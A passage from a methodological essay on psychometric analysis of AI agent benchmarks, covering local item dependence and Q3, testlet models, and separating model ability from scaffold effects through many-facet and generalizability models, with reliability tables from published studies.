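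The main difficulty is the amount of data needed. If every task can depend on three abilities, each task has four parameters before any constraints, so 100 tasks have 400. With 25 agents, the program must estimate each task's four parameters from 25 results. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared the 1PL with the 2PL, the 3PL and a multidimensional model on results from nine language models. The 1PL predicted held-out results best in three of four categories, and the 3PL did so in the fourth. Sun and colleagues' two-ability fit to CORE-Bench failed to converge, which also suggests that more complex models are hard to fit with this little data.

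*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted IRT models with one to four abilities to data from 134 AI models and 5,055 items, then tested them on the complete responses of AI models left out of the fit. Predictions improved sharply up to three abilities and barely with a fourth, but the two-ability version had the best BIC. A panel of over a hundred varied AI models can therefore support a search for unknown abilities, though the number of abilities remains somewhat uncertain even with that many models.

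Most scientific-agent benchmarks have much smaller tables, so the analyst should assign each task to a domain in advance, give each domain one ability, and estimate only the correlations between those abilities. The model then has as many item parameters as an ordinary 2PL, or as a 1PL if discriminations are equal within each domain. The estimated correlations will still be imprecise. Even if 25 agents' abilities in two domains were known exactly and had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the correlation in a wider population of such agents would run from 0.59 to 0.91. Measurement error and the inclusion of agents from the same family widen the interval further.

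With 15 agents, it is usually better to fit the 1PL and report each agent's pass rate by domain next to the rate the single ability predicts. If an agent passes 14 of 20 chemistry tasks where the model predicts 9, and the standard deviation of that count is about 2.2, the gap is a little over two standard deviations. One gap of that size is unsurprising among 15 agents and several domains. If the agent exceeds the prediction again on new chemistry tasks, a second ability becomes the better explanation.

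## Checking whether tasks are independent given ability

A missing second ability affects every task in a domain, while local dependence links results on particular tasks among agents of equal ability. It arises only when something the tasks share helps some agents and hurts others that are equally able. Shared difficulty alone does not cause it. For example, if a corrupted data file makes every agent fail two tasks, both tasks get a high difficulty estimate (b), but neither result helps to predict the other.

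### How research tasks become dependent

Subproblems that build on each other are the clearest case of dependence, as in SciCode when a model has to reuse its own earlier code. Tian and colleagues also allow runs that use reference code instead, which is the setup *SciCode-Verified* describes. Anyone who downloads a table of SciCode results should therefore check which setup produced it.

Tasks can also share a source. CORE-Bench has three tasks per paper, so an agent that knows a paper's software has an advantage on all three. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared sources on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics questions from templates. A model's score varied between tests with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each test had ten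 variants from each of ten templates.

An agent can fail several rubric criteria together when one step goes wrong. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes a research agent's results on 40 end-to-end research projects with 507 scored criteria. According to the paper, in 16 of the projects the agent scored zero on criteria that asked for repeated runs or statistical tests, mainly because it was short of resources. The same shortage made it fail criteria on ablations (experiments that remove one component of a method) and on generalization. All of this work tends to come last in a project, so an agent that budgets badly fails these criteria together.

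Brueckner and colleagues found similar clusters in K-Bench. Required output files were missing from 65% of runs that were cut short and 68% of runs that the agent ended too early. Some of this clustering may reflect ability, since the weakest models had the most runs cut short.

A shared software environment has the same effect. Five tasks might run in one container with an outdated plotting library. An agent that thinks to upgrade it passes all five, and an equally able agent that doesn't may fail all five.

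An automated grader creates dependence if its errors favour some agents over others. For example, a grader that favours confident prose may give a confident agent higher marks on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated how much halo remained in language models' marks for different traits of the same essay, on a scale like a correlation. The median was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, mostly below the values for human raters. These estimates are rough because they depend heavily on how the analyst calibrates the raters.

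Asking the judge about one criterion at a time should reduce halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method for that reason, although grading each criterion separately requires more calls than grading a whole rubric at once. Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

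Finally, some agents carry memory from one task to the next. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) treats experience accumulated across tasks as one of three levels of research on long-running agents. If an agent works out how to install a difficult package and saves the instructions, it will do better on every later task that needs the package. Its results then depend on the order of the tasks as well as on its ability.

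### What ignoring dependence costs

Consider a benchmark of 20 subproblems in five groups of four. Among agents of equal ability, results within a group correlate at 0.5 and results in different groups are unrelated. The formula used earlier for families of related agents also gives the effective number of items:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8

where N is the number of items, m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. The 20 subproblems carry as much information as eight independent ones, so the true standard error is √2.5, or about 1.6, times the one that the software prints.

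If every subproblem has a = 1 and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each, the printed standard error is 0.45 and the true one is 0.71. For the difference between two such agents, the printed standard error is 0.63 and the true one is 1.00. A gap of 1.4 units would look statistically significant, at 2.2 standard errors, but it is actually 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck.

Adding more items to the same groups soon stops helping, because a group never provides more information than 1/ρ independent items, which is two when ρ is 0.5. PaperBench is an extreme case, with about 416 criteria per paper written by Starace and colleagues. Even if criteria for the same paper correlated at only 0.05 after accounting for ability, all 8,316 together would provide about as much information as 380 independent criteria.

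*Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* notes that ignoring dependence also biases the estimated discriminations. The general ability estimated by a 2PL model may include whatever a large group of linked items has in common, which makes those items appear to discriminate better than they do.

### Yen's Q3

The usual check is Q3, a statistic that the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It has four steps:

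1. Fit the IRT model and save the estimated abilities and item parameters.
2. For each agent and item, subtract the predicted chance of success from the result (1 or 0). The difference is the residual.
3. For each pair of items, correlate the two sets of residuals across agents. This correlation is Q3.
4. Compare Q3 with a threshold, or with values from simulated data in which the items are independent.

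The next table gives an example with six agents. Items A and B are subproblems of one problem, and item C is a separate task. All three have a = 1 and b = 0, so each agent has the same predicted chance of success on all three.

| Ability θ | Predicted chance | A: result (residual) | B: result (residual) | C: result (residual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0 (−0.12) | 0 (−0.12) | 0 (−0.12) |
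| −1 | 0.27 | 1 (+0.73) | 1 (+0.73) | 0 (−0.27) |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.50) |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0 (−0.73) | 1 (+0.27) | 1 (+0.27) |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 (+0.12) | 1 (+0.12) | 1 (+0.12) |

Ability accounts for more than half of the correlation between A and C, which falls from 0.33 in the raw results to a Q3 of 0.13. It accounts for almost none of the correlation between A and B, which is 0.71 in the raw results and has a Q3 of 0.70.

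Q3 is slightly negative on average even when items are independent. The average over all pairs is about −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, because the fitting program sets each agent's ability so that the agent's residuals roughly cancel out. An average near zero is therefore not evidence that the items are independent. For the 20 subproblems above, the average is −0.05 with or without dependence. If they are equally difficult, dependence would make Q3 about 0.43 within groups and −0.14 between groups, and the positive and negative values would offset each other in the average.

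For this reason, a common rule flags a pair when its Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average. *Translation, cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation* applies this rule to a Swedish questionnaire about age-friendly cities. The average Q3 across pairs of its 23 questions was −0.044, so the cutoff was 0.156. Of the 253 pairs, 22 exceeded the cutoff, and in 21 of those, both questions were on the same topic.

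### Q3 with few agents

In the six-agent example, tasks B and C differ only in the result of the agent at θ = −1. That one result changes the Q3 with task A from 0.70 to 0.13.

Twenty-five agents are still too few to judge individual pairs. When two items are independent, their estimated correlation varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 1), where N is now the number of agents. For 25 agents this is 0.20, so roughly 16% of independent pairs would exceed the cutoff by chance. With 100 tasks, that is about 800 false positives among 4,950 pairs. The rate falls to about 2% with 100 agents and almost to zero with 400. Related agents make the problem worse because their chance results tend to match. On a hard task that only two or three agents pass, those few results determine the whole correlation.

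A fixed cutoff also ignores the number of items, which affects how Q3 varies. Simulated reference values are better. The analyst can reuse the tables simulated to test the stability of the difficulty estimates and record the Q3 values from each refit. These tables satisfy local independence by construction, so the recorded values show how large Q3 gets by chance. Simulation helps guard against false alarms, but data from 25 agents still provide little information about any single pair of items.

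When the groups are known in advance, averaging Q3 over all within-group pairs solves much of the problem. The 20 subproblems have 30 such pairs, and with 25 agents their average has a standard error of about 0.04, small enough to detect even a within-group correlation of 0.17. To test the result, the analyst can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups give an average at least as high as the real groups do.

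### Evidence from question sets and rubrics

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) published the largest set of Q3 results in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They fitted 3PL models to five question benchmarks, using 3,467 to 4,680 LLMs for each. The last column shows how many pairs had Q3 values more than 0.20 above the average.

| Benchmark | Average Q3 | Pairs above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.002 | 0.2% |
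| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.011 | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and suggest that shared templates or topics explain the exceptions. The small share of pairs above the cutoff is better evidence for this than the averages, which would be expected to be near zero anyway. With thousands of models, almost no pairs would exceed 0.20 by chance, so the flagged pairs are probably dependent. Li and colleagues had also removed items that correlated weakly with the total score, so the figures cover only the remaining items.

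In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues report a less reassuring result from their leaderboard data, where some pairs of questions remained linked under every factor structure they tried. The two results are compatible because a table with 4,000 models can reveal correlations far below 0.20, and a benchmark can have a small minority of linked pairs while most are close to independent. Some of the links may also reflect tendencies that related models share.

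For rubrics, the best evidence comes from Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They treated the criteria as items and 48 responses to the same prompt as test-takers. A language model judged each response on each criterion, and they fitted a two-parameter model to each prompt's table of judgments. To test each pair of criteria for independence, they estimated the quality of each response from the other criteria only.

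They then simulated ten tables per prompt from the fitted model and put them through the same steps. They needed this baseline because a quality estimate based on a few criteria is imprecise, which leaves some positive correlation in the residuals even when the criteria are independent. On one set of science prompts, the average Q3 was 0.07 in the real data and 0.11 in the simulated data, so comparing the real value with zero would have wrongly suggested dependence.

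Between 12% and 17% of criterion pairs crossed the threshold in one direction or the other, depending on the dataset, compared with about 5% expected if the criteria were independent. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% had an unusually high Q3, compared with 10% to 12% in the simulations. Pairs with dissimilar wording showed almost no excess over the simulations. Response quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria.

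Neither set of figures applies to agentic research tasks. The question benchmarks use short, separate questions that don't share an environment or build on earlier answers. The rubric study covers written answers, where a crashed experiment can't make five criteria fail at once, and its test-takers are responses to one prompt instead of different agents. Agentic criteria that fail together can also be worded differently, such as "reports a confidence interval" and "tests on a second dataset". But the rubric study's method does apply, and 48 test-takers is closer to the size of a typical agent panel than 4,000.

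### Evidence from agentic tasks

No one appears to have published a Q3 analysis of an agentic research benchmark. The closest evidence is Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Across 129 submitted agents, differences between repositories accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variance in an agent's results, or 1.2% after a rough adjustment for task difficulty. Qiu calculated this separately for each agent, which holds ability constant, so the 1.2% is close to a within-group correlation in the sense used here.

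SWE-bench Verified has about 42 tasks per repository, so even a correlation of 0.012 matters. If the aim is to predict performance on other repositories, the standard error should be about 20% larger than one that assumes the tasks are independent. The steps of one research project are probably more dependent than these tasks, which share a codebase but don't build on each other's answers.

Raw correlations within a source are often much higher, but they include shared difficulty, which an IRT model already accounts for through b. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial-maintenance questions, reports a correlation of about 0.9 between questions generated from the same rule, so its questions estimate a plain average only as precisely as about 130 independent ones would. Qiu's corresponding figure for GSM-Symbolic is 0.74, but it comes from a single model, so it cannot show how much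 of the correlation comes from shared difficulty.

Raw correlations between rubric criteria have a similar limitation. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), correlations between five criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts. Correlations of this size could arise because better attempts score higher on everything, with no further link between the criteria. Q3 would show whether there is such a link. Among the science benchmarks, SciCode is the natural place to start because its subproblems are already grouped.

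### Reducing or modelling the dependence

Evaluators can prevent some dependence when they run the tests by supplying reference answers for earlier steps, rebuilding the environment for every run, clearing the agent's memory and grading each criterion separately. But this makes the tests less realistic. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) notes that starting fresh measures something different from starting with the usual history, and that starting with the history may predict real use better. If memory is part of the product, it is better to keep it and run the tasks in several random orders.

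The simplest remedy for the remaining dependence is the one suggested for small panels, which is to give each group of subproblems a single graded score. Links between subproblems in the same group then no longer matter, and the 20 subproblems become five items with five grades each. The analyst loses information about which subproblem failed and needs enough agents at each grade to estimate the thresholds.

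The graded-response model is usually the better choice for such items because it can give a group lower discrimination when its subproblems are dependent. The basic partial-credit model gives every point equal weight, so four subproblems that always pass or fail together count four times as much as a single task. With a small panel, one discrimination shared by all groups of the same size is easier to estimate than a separate one for each group.

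Deciding which criteria to group can be harder for rubrics than for subproblems. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) scores written answers using a map of which criteria are prerequisites for others, and a similar map could define the groups. People checked whether the map's links were correct but not how many were missing, so calculating Q3 between groups is still worthwhile.

A testlet model keeps the separate items and adds a term for the group, or testlet:

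P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ + γ − b)))

Here γ (gamma) is an agent's extra strength or weakness on one group of items. Each agent has its own γ for each group, which applies to every item in that group. In the model, γ is normally distributed across agents with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is zero, the formula is the ordinary 2PL. *Joint Testlet Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Paired Local Item Dependence* explains that the model with γ is a form of the bifactor model, with a specific ability for each group.

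The table below converts σ into the correlation between pass-or-fail results within a group, for items with a = 1 and agents with a 50% chance of success. The last two columns give the ratio of the true standard error to the one reported when the analyst ignores the groups.

| σ | Correlation within a group | Groups of 4 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
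| 1.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2.6 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

When σ is 1, agents' strength on one group of tasks varies as much as their general ability typically does, yet the correlation is only 0.17. Pairs of tasks linked this strongly could fall below the usual Q3 cutoff of 0.2. A correlation of 0.5, as in the example of 20 subproblems, requires very strong links, such as an early step that determines the results of the rest.

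The testlet model makes the best use of the data when it fits, but it needs the most agents. With 25 agents, estimating one σ for all groups is more realistic than estimating a separate σ for each, and the prior will still influence the result. The fit also doesn't show why an agent did well on a group, since it may have known the paper or got the installation right.

Keeping one item per group removes the dependence within groups but discards results. In the example, five subproblems remain, and the standard error rises from 0.71 to 0.89. The loss is small when the items in a group are very strongly dependent. At a within-group correlation of 0.9, four items give only as much information as 1.08 independent ones, so using a single item avoids most of the work of running and grading the group.

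The last option is to keep the fitted model and correct only the standard errors by resampling whole groups of items, just as whole families of agents are resampled. The analyst re-estimates each agent's ability from every draw and uses the spread of the estimates as the new standard error. This doesn't require modeling the dependence, but it needs many groups and doesn't correct any bias in the item parameters.

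Qiu tested this kind of resampling on plain pass rates, checking how often a 95% interval contained the true score. Coverage was 97% with 50 templates of two problems each, 85% with ten templates of ten problems, and 53% with 20 tasks from each of two SWE-bench repositories. The five groups in the example are therefore too few to rely on. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from separate, earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which gave 93% to 98% coverage on the tests with few sources. A new scientific benchmark with only a few papers could likewise use a ρ estimated from a similar benchmark with more papers.

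## Separating the model from the software around it

Fitting an IRT model to a table with one row per agent produces a separate ability estimate for the same AI model under each scaffold it ran in. The analyst has to decide whether to treat the AI model or the pair of AI model and scaffold as the test-taker.

A laboratory choosing an agent to use should treat the model and scaffold together as the test-taker, because it will run that combination and benefits if the two happen to suit each other. A researcher asking whether a new model is better at science than its predecessor needs an estimate of the model's ability that would hold up in a different scaffold, perhaps one that nobody has built yet. For this researcher, any gain in score because the model happens to suit the scaffold used in the test is measurement error.

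### Changing the scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard

The choice would hardly matter if a better scaffold helped every model equally. The table below compares scores for the four models that ran in both CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark, and Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. The scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages. Where a model ran in CORE-Agent at two reasoning settings, the table gives the better score. The last column gives the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is in roughly the same units as IRT ability.

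| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +1.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −0.36 |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks, so some of this is luck. But the changes for the two Opus models differ by 1.93, about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to luck even though they are the most extreme pair in the table. The leaderboard team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025) suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

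Nicholas Carlini, who submitted the Claude Code scaffold, also found grading errors. Some correct answers were marked wrong over tiny rounding differences, and some vague tasks had more than one valid reading. The team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed a ninth, whose dataset was no longer online. This raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, which appears in brackets beside the original score on Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. Since the team regraded only that agent, comparing its 95% with the 42% in CORE-Agent would mix the effects of the scaffold and the grading.

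In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repaired the whole benchmark. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, fixed or removed them, and added 10 new tasks, for a total of 39. They then ran each of three models in three scaffolds.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 90% |
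| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points to 8. The tasks had changed as well as the grading, so it isn't clear how much of the original gap was a grading artefact. Other models still depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 is 31 points behind the next model in CORE-Agent and one task ahead of both Claude models in OpenCode. (Its reasoning effort was medium in CORE-Agent and high in OpenCode, but in OpenAI's own scaffold that difference was worth only one task.)

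### Adding a model ability and a scaffold ability

The simplest way to separate the two is to give each its own ability and add them:

log-odds of success = θ + s − b

where θ is now the ability of the model alone and s is the scaffold's. *Agent psychometrics*, which also predicts difficulty from features of the task, uses this form to combine leaderboards. Two leaderboards rarely include the same agents, but they often share models or scaffolds, and these put all the results on one scale.

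The paper tests the formula on agents excluded from the fit, whose model and scaffold each appeared in the fitting data in other pairings. The formula ranked a random pass above a random failure 93.0% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 85.2% and 83.9% using only each task's pass rate among other agents. A standard IRT model, with one ability per agent and the held-out agents' results included in its fitting data, reached 94.9% and 93.5%. Adding the model's and scaffold's abilities therefore gives most of the improvement over pass rates that the standard model gives.

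This is good evidence that the sum is useful for filling in a table. It's weaker evidence about rankings, because most of the score comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones, and swapping two agents of similar ability would hardly change it. If model and scaffold abilities add, changing the scaffold can never change which of two models ranks higher. The formula would have to move all four Claude models in the first table by the same amount, about 0.62, which is off by nearly a full unit for each Opus model. *Agent psychometrics* warns that additivity may no longer hold as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. The formula also can't handle a model or scaffold that isn't in the data, and the paper leaves out agents that combine several models or don't disclose which one they use.

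### Many-facet models and generalizability theory

The additive formula is a basic many-facet Rasch model. A facet is any condition of the test that could have been different, such as the scaffold, the task or the judge, and each facet gets its own term. The severity term for judges, described earlier for K-Bench, is another example. A fuller model adds terms for combinations:

log-odds of success = θ + s − b + (model × scaffold) + (task × model) + (task × scaffold)

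Each term in brackets is a bonus or a handicap. The model × scaffold term captures the extra benefit Opus 4.5 gets from Claude Code. The task × model term might reflect a model's knowledge of one paper's software, and the task × scaffold term might reflect a tool that helps with tasks whose answers are in a figure.

With dozens of models there are hundreds of these bonuses, too many to estimate well one at a time. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, instead estimates how large each kind of bonus typically is, as a variance. From the variances it calculates how reliable a ranking would be under any test design, including designs that nobody has run. For ranking models, the formula is

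reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MS/S + V_MT/T + 3.29/(S × T))

V_M is the variance of the models' abilities, V_MS and V_MT are the variances of the model × scaffold and task × model terms, S is the number of scaffolds and T is the number of tasks. The value 3.29 is π²/3, the variance of the logistic distribution, and represents the random variation in a single run. Scaffold quality, task difficulty and the task × scaffold term don't appear because they raise or lower all models together if every model faces the same tasks in the same scaffolds. On an incomplete leaderboard, these effects don't fully cancel.

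Suppose that V_M is 1, V_MS is 0.5 and every model runs in two scaffolds. The scaffold term then adds 0.5/2 = 0.25 to the denominator, so reliability can't exceed 1/1.25 = 0.80 however many tasks there are. With 50 tasks and V_MT = 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.033), or 0.77. Reliability here is the squared correlation between estimated and true abilities. If abilities are normally distributed, a value of 0.77 means that about one in six randomly chosen pairs of models is in the wrong order.

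The next table spends the same 100 runs per model in different ways.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Reliability | Reliability with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Adding a second scaffold helps far more than adding any number of tasks. After four, each additional scaffold helps only a little and takes engineering time to get working with every model, so few teams would add more.

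If the test-taker is the model-scaffold pair, scaffold quality and the model × scaffold term count as real differences, and only the terms that involve tasks remain as error. If scaffold quality has a variance of 0.5 and the task × scaffold term has a variance of 1, the real differences have a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The error with 50 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50 = 0.11, so reliability is 0.95. The same benchmark can therefore rank pairs very reliably but models only moderately well.

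### Reliability on nine agent benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated these variances from 29,923 runs on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The paper fitted the many-facet model to each benchmark by Bayesian sampling, and then a joint version to all nine.

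Reliability for pairs was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark. For models it ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.84 on CORE-Bench Hard. At 0.15, more than a third of random pairs of models would be in the wrong order. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most 0.10 on any benchmark. The scientific benchmarks did comparatively well:

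| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for pairs | Reliability for models | For models, unlimited tasks | Agreement between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| SciCode | 17 | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Agreement between scaffolds is the correlation to expect between models' results in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks. (That column gives posterior means and the other reliabilities are medians. The median agreement for CORE-Bench Hard is 0.85.)

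Agreement on CORE-Bench Hard is high despite the reversal between the two Opus models because its leaderboard scores range from 4% to 78%, and the weakest models do badly in any scaffold. As with general factors, agreement across 34 very unequal models is weak evidence about the order of the best four.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for agreement is 0.63 to 0.95 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.00 to 0.58 on Online Mind2Web. ScienceAgentBench has 25 combinations of model and scaffold for 19 models and two scaffolds, so only six models ran with both, and those six supply all the direct evidence on whether scaffolds change how models rank. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a smaller study of safety benchmarks, used five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. It estimated a reliability of 0.25 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether reliability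 is low or high.

SciCode's figures need further caution because every model in these data solves fewer than 10% of its tasks. The reliability formula sets the error variance from luck in one run at 3.29, whatever the pass rate. By Fisher information, a pass-or-fail result has an error variance of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a pass rate of 50% and 21 at 5%. In the worked example with two scaffolds and 50 tasks, using 21 would lower the reliability from 0.77 to 0.68. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that reliability on the log-odds scale doesn't translate directly into stable percentages, and that the two differ most where scores are very low. The figures for pairs are probably too high for the same reason, as each pair has only one scaffold's runs to average over.

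Many-facet models can also estimate how far an AI model's level would shift under new conditions, which matters for claims such as "this model can reproduce half of published papers". For such claims, scaffold quality counts as error because it can change the models' levels even when it doesn't change how they rank. In the worked example, this reduces the reliability from 0.77 to 0.64, even if the task difficulties are known exactly. On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found too little signal for any reliable statement about absolute scores.

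### Pooling benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75. In their joint fit, models' general ability has a variance of 0.61. Their bonuses have a variance of 0.27 for particular benchmarks, 0.13 for particular scaffolds, and 0.30 for particular combinations of the two. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability from one benchmark is therefore 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or 0.47. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the reliability to 0.76.

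The resulting model estimates agreed better with four outside benchmarks than plain average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. Each comparison used only 6 to 20 models, and every interval for the improvement included zero.

For scientific work, pooling helps less than it appears to, because the nine benchmarks include web browsing, customer service and programming contests, and the pooled ranking therefore reflects agentic work in general. Pooling only the three scientific benchmarks would give about 0.65 by the same arithmetic, though the true figure might be higher because they probably have more in common than the full nine. The data also include a customer-service scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues excluded from their own analysis because benchmark data had leaked into it.

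### When a task's difficulty depends on the scaffold

In the joint fit, the task × scaffold term has a standard deviation of 1.03, compared with 0.88 for the task × model term. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the scaffold term's true standard deviation is larger. Apart from any overall improvement, then, changing the scaffold probably affects which tasks an agent solves more than changing the model does.

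In the separate fits for each benchmark, the task × scaffold term is larger than the task × model term on five of the nine, including ScienceAgentBench, and smaller on the other four, including SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard. On CORE-Bench Hard, task × scaffold accounts for 0.5% of the variance and task × model for 6.3%.

A standard IRT model gives each task one difficulty. If a scaffold typically shifts that difficulty by 1.03 units from its average, a task with an average of b = 0 might have b = −1 in one scaffold and b = 1 in another. An agent with θ = 0 would pass it 73% of the time in the first and 27% in the second. Averaging over models that share a scaffold doesn't remove the shift, because it affects all of them. With two scaffolds, the standard error of a task's average difficulty can't fall below 1.03/√2, or 0.73, even with a thousand models.

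Fitted difficulties are still useful. The standard deviation of task difficulty within a benchmark is 2.41 in the joint fit (a variance of 5.8), so difficulties from two scaffolds should correlate at about 5.8/(5.8 + 1.06), or 0.85. Easy tasks will mostly stay easy under a different scaffold, but the order of tasks with similar difficulties probably won't carry over.

On the repaired CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It failed seven tasks in each scaffold and only one in both, about the overlap expected by chance. With one run per task, we can't separate the scaffold's effect from luck, but the kinds of failure suggest that the scaffold matters. Across all three models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures were wrong calculations or choices of metric, while none of OpenCode's 20 were. Most of OpenCode's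 failures were timeouts or failed package installations. Nadgir and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 read answers off an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its runs in OpenAI's scaffold. When an agent did this after giving up on the paper's code, it was right only about half the time. A task whose code is hard to run is therefore likely to be harder in CORE-Agent.

### Which runs to buy

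To separate the effects of models and scaffolds, at least some models must run in the same two or more scaffolds. If every model runs only in its developer's scaffold, no statistical method can tell a strong model from a strong scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used a fully crossed design, with three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, for 180 runs. GPT-4o tied with one of the two Claude models in one scaffold, tied with the other in a second, and came last in a third. Most gaps between models were about one task, so 15 tasks are too few to establish the models' order. The design suits this purpose, though, and a team could use it with 50 tasks.

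One objection to ranking models by their average over scaffolds is that the average includes pairings nobody would choose. If developers train models for their own scaffolds, GPT-5.4's 51% in CORE-Agent is poor evidence of what the model can do for a scientist. The leaderboard team has drawn a similar conclusion and is considering ways to find scaffolds that suit particular models. But a score from the developer's scaffold alone can't show how much of that performance would carry over to other scaffolds.

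A reasonable compromise is to run every model both in its developer's scaffold and in one shared open scaffold. The IRT fit should keep each model-scaffold pair as a separate row. Developer-scaffold rows allow a comparison of products, and shared-scaffold rows allow a comparison of models under equal conditions. The change in ranking between the two sets directly shows how much a claim about models depends on the software around them. With only two or three scaffolds, this check is more informative than an estimate of scaffold variance, which would come largely from the prior.

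## Finding faulty tasks and gaps in difficulty

An IRT fit describes the tasks as well as the agents, so it can reveal tasks that may be faulty and levels of ability that the tasks cover poorly. The main sign that a task may be faulty is a discrimination near or below zero. With a small panel or a 1PL fit, the sign is instead a correlation near or below zero between the results on that task and the score on the other tasks.

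### What a low discrimination can mean

A wrong answer key often makes discrimination negative, because strong agents find the right answer and the grader marks it wrong. An ambiguous instruction tends to push discrimination towards zero, because capable agents split between the possible readings. A grader can also reward the wrong thing, such as how a model writes dollar amounts. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a GSM8K question on which "$7" passed and "$7.00" failed. In a broken software environment, the result can similarly depend on whether an agent's scaffold happens to avoid the fault. If every agent fails, discrimination can't be estimated, and the fault shows up only as extreme difficulty.

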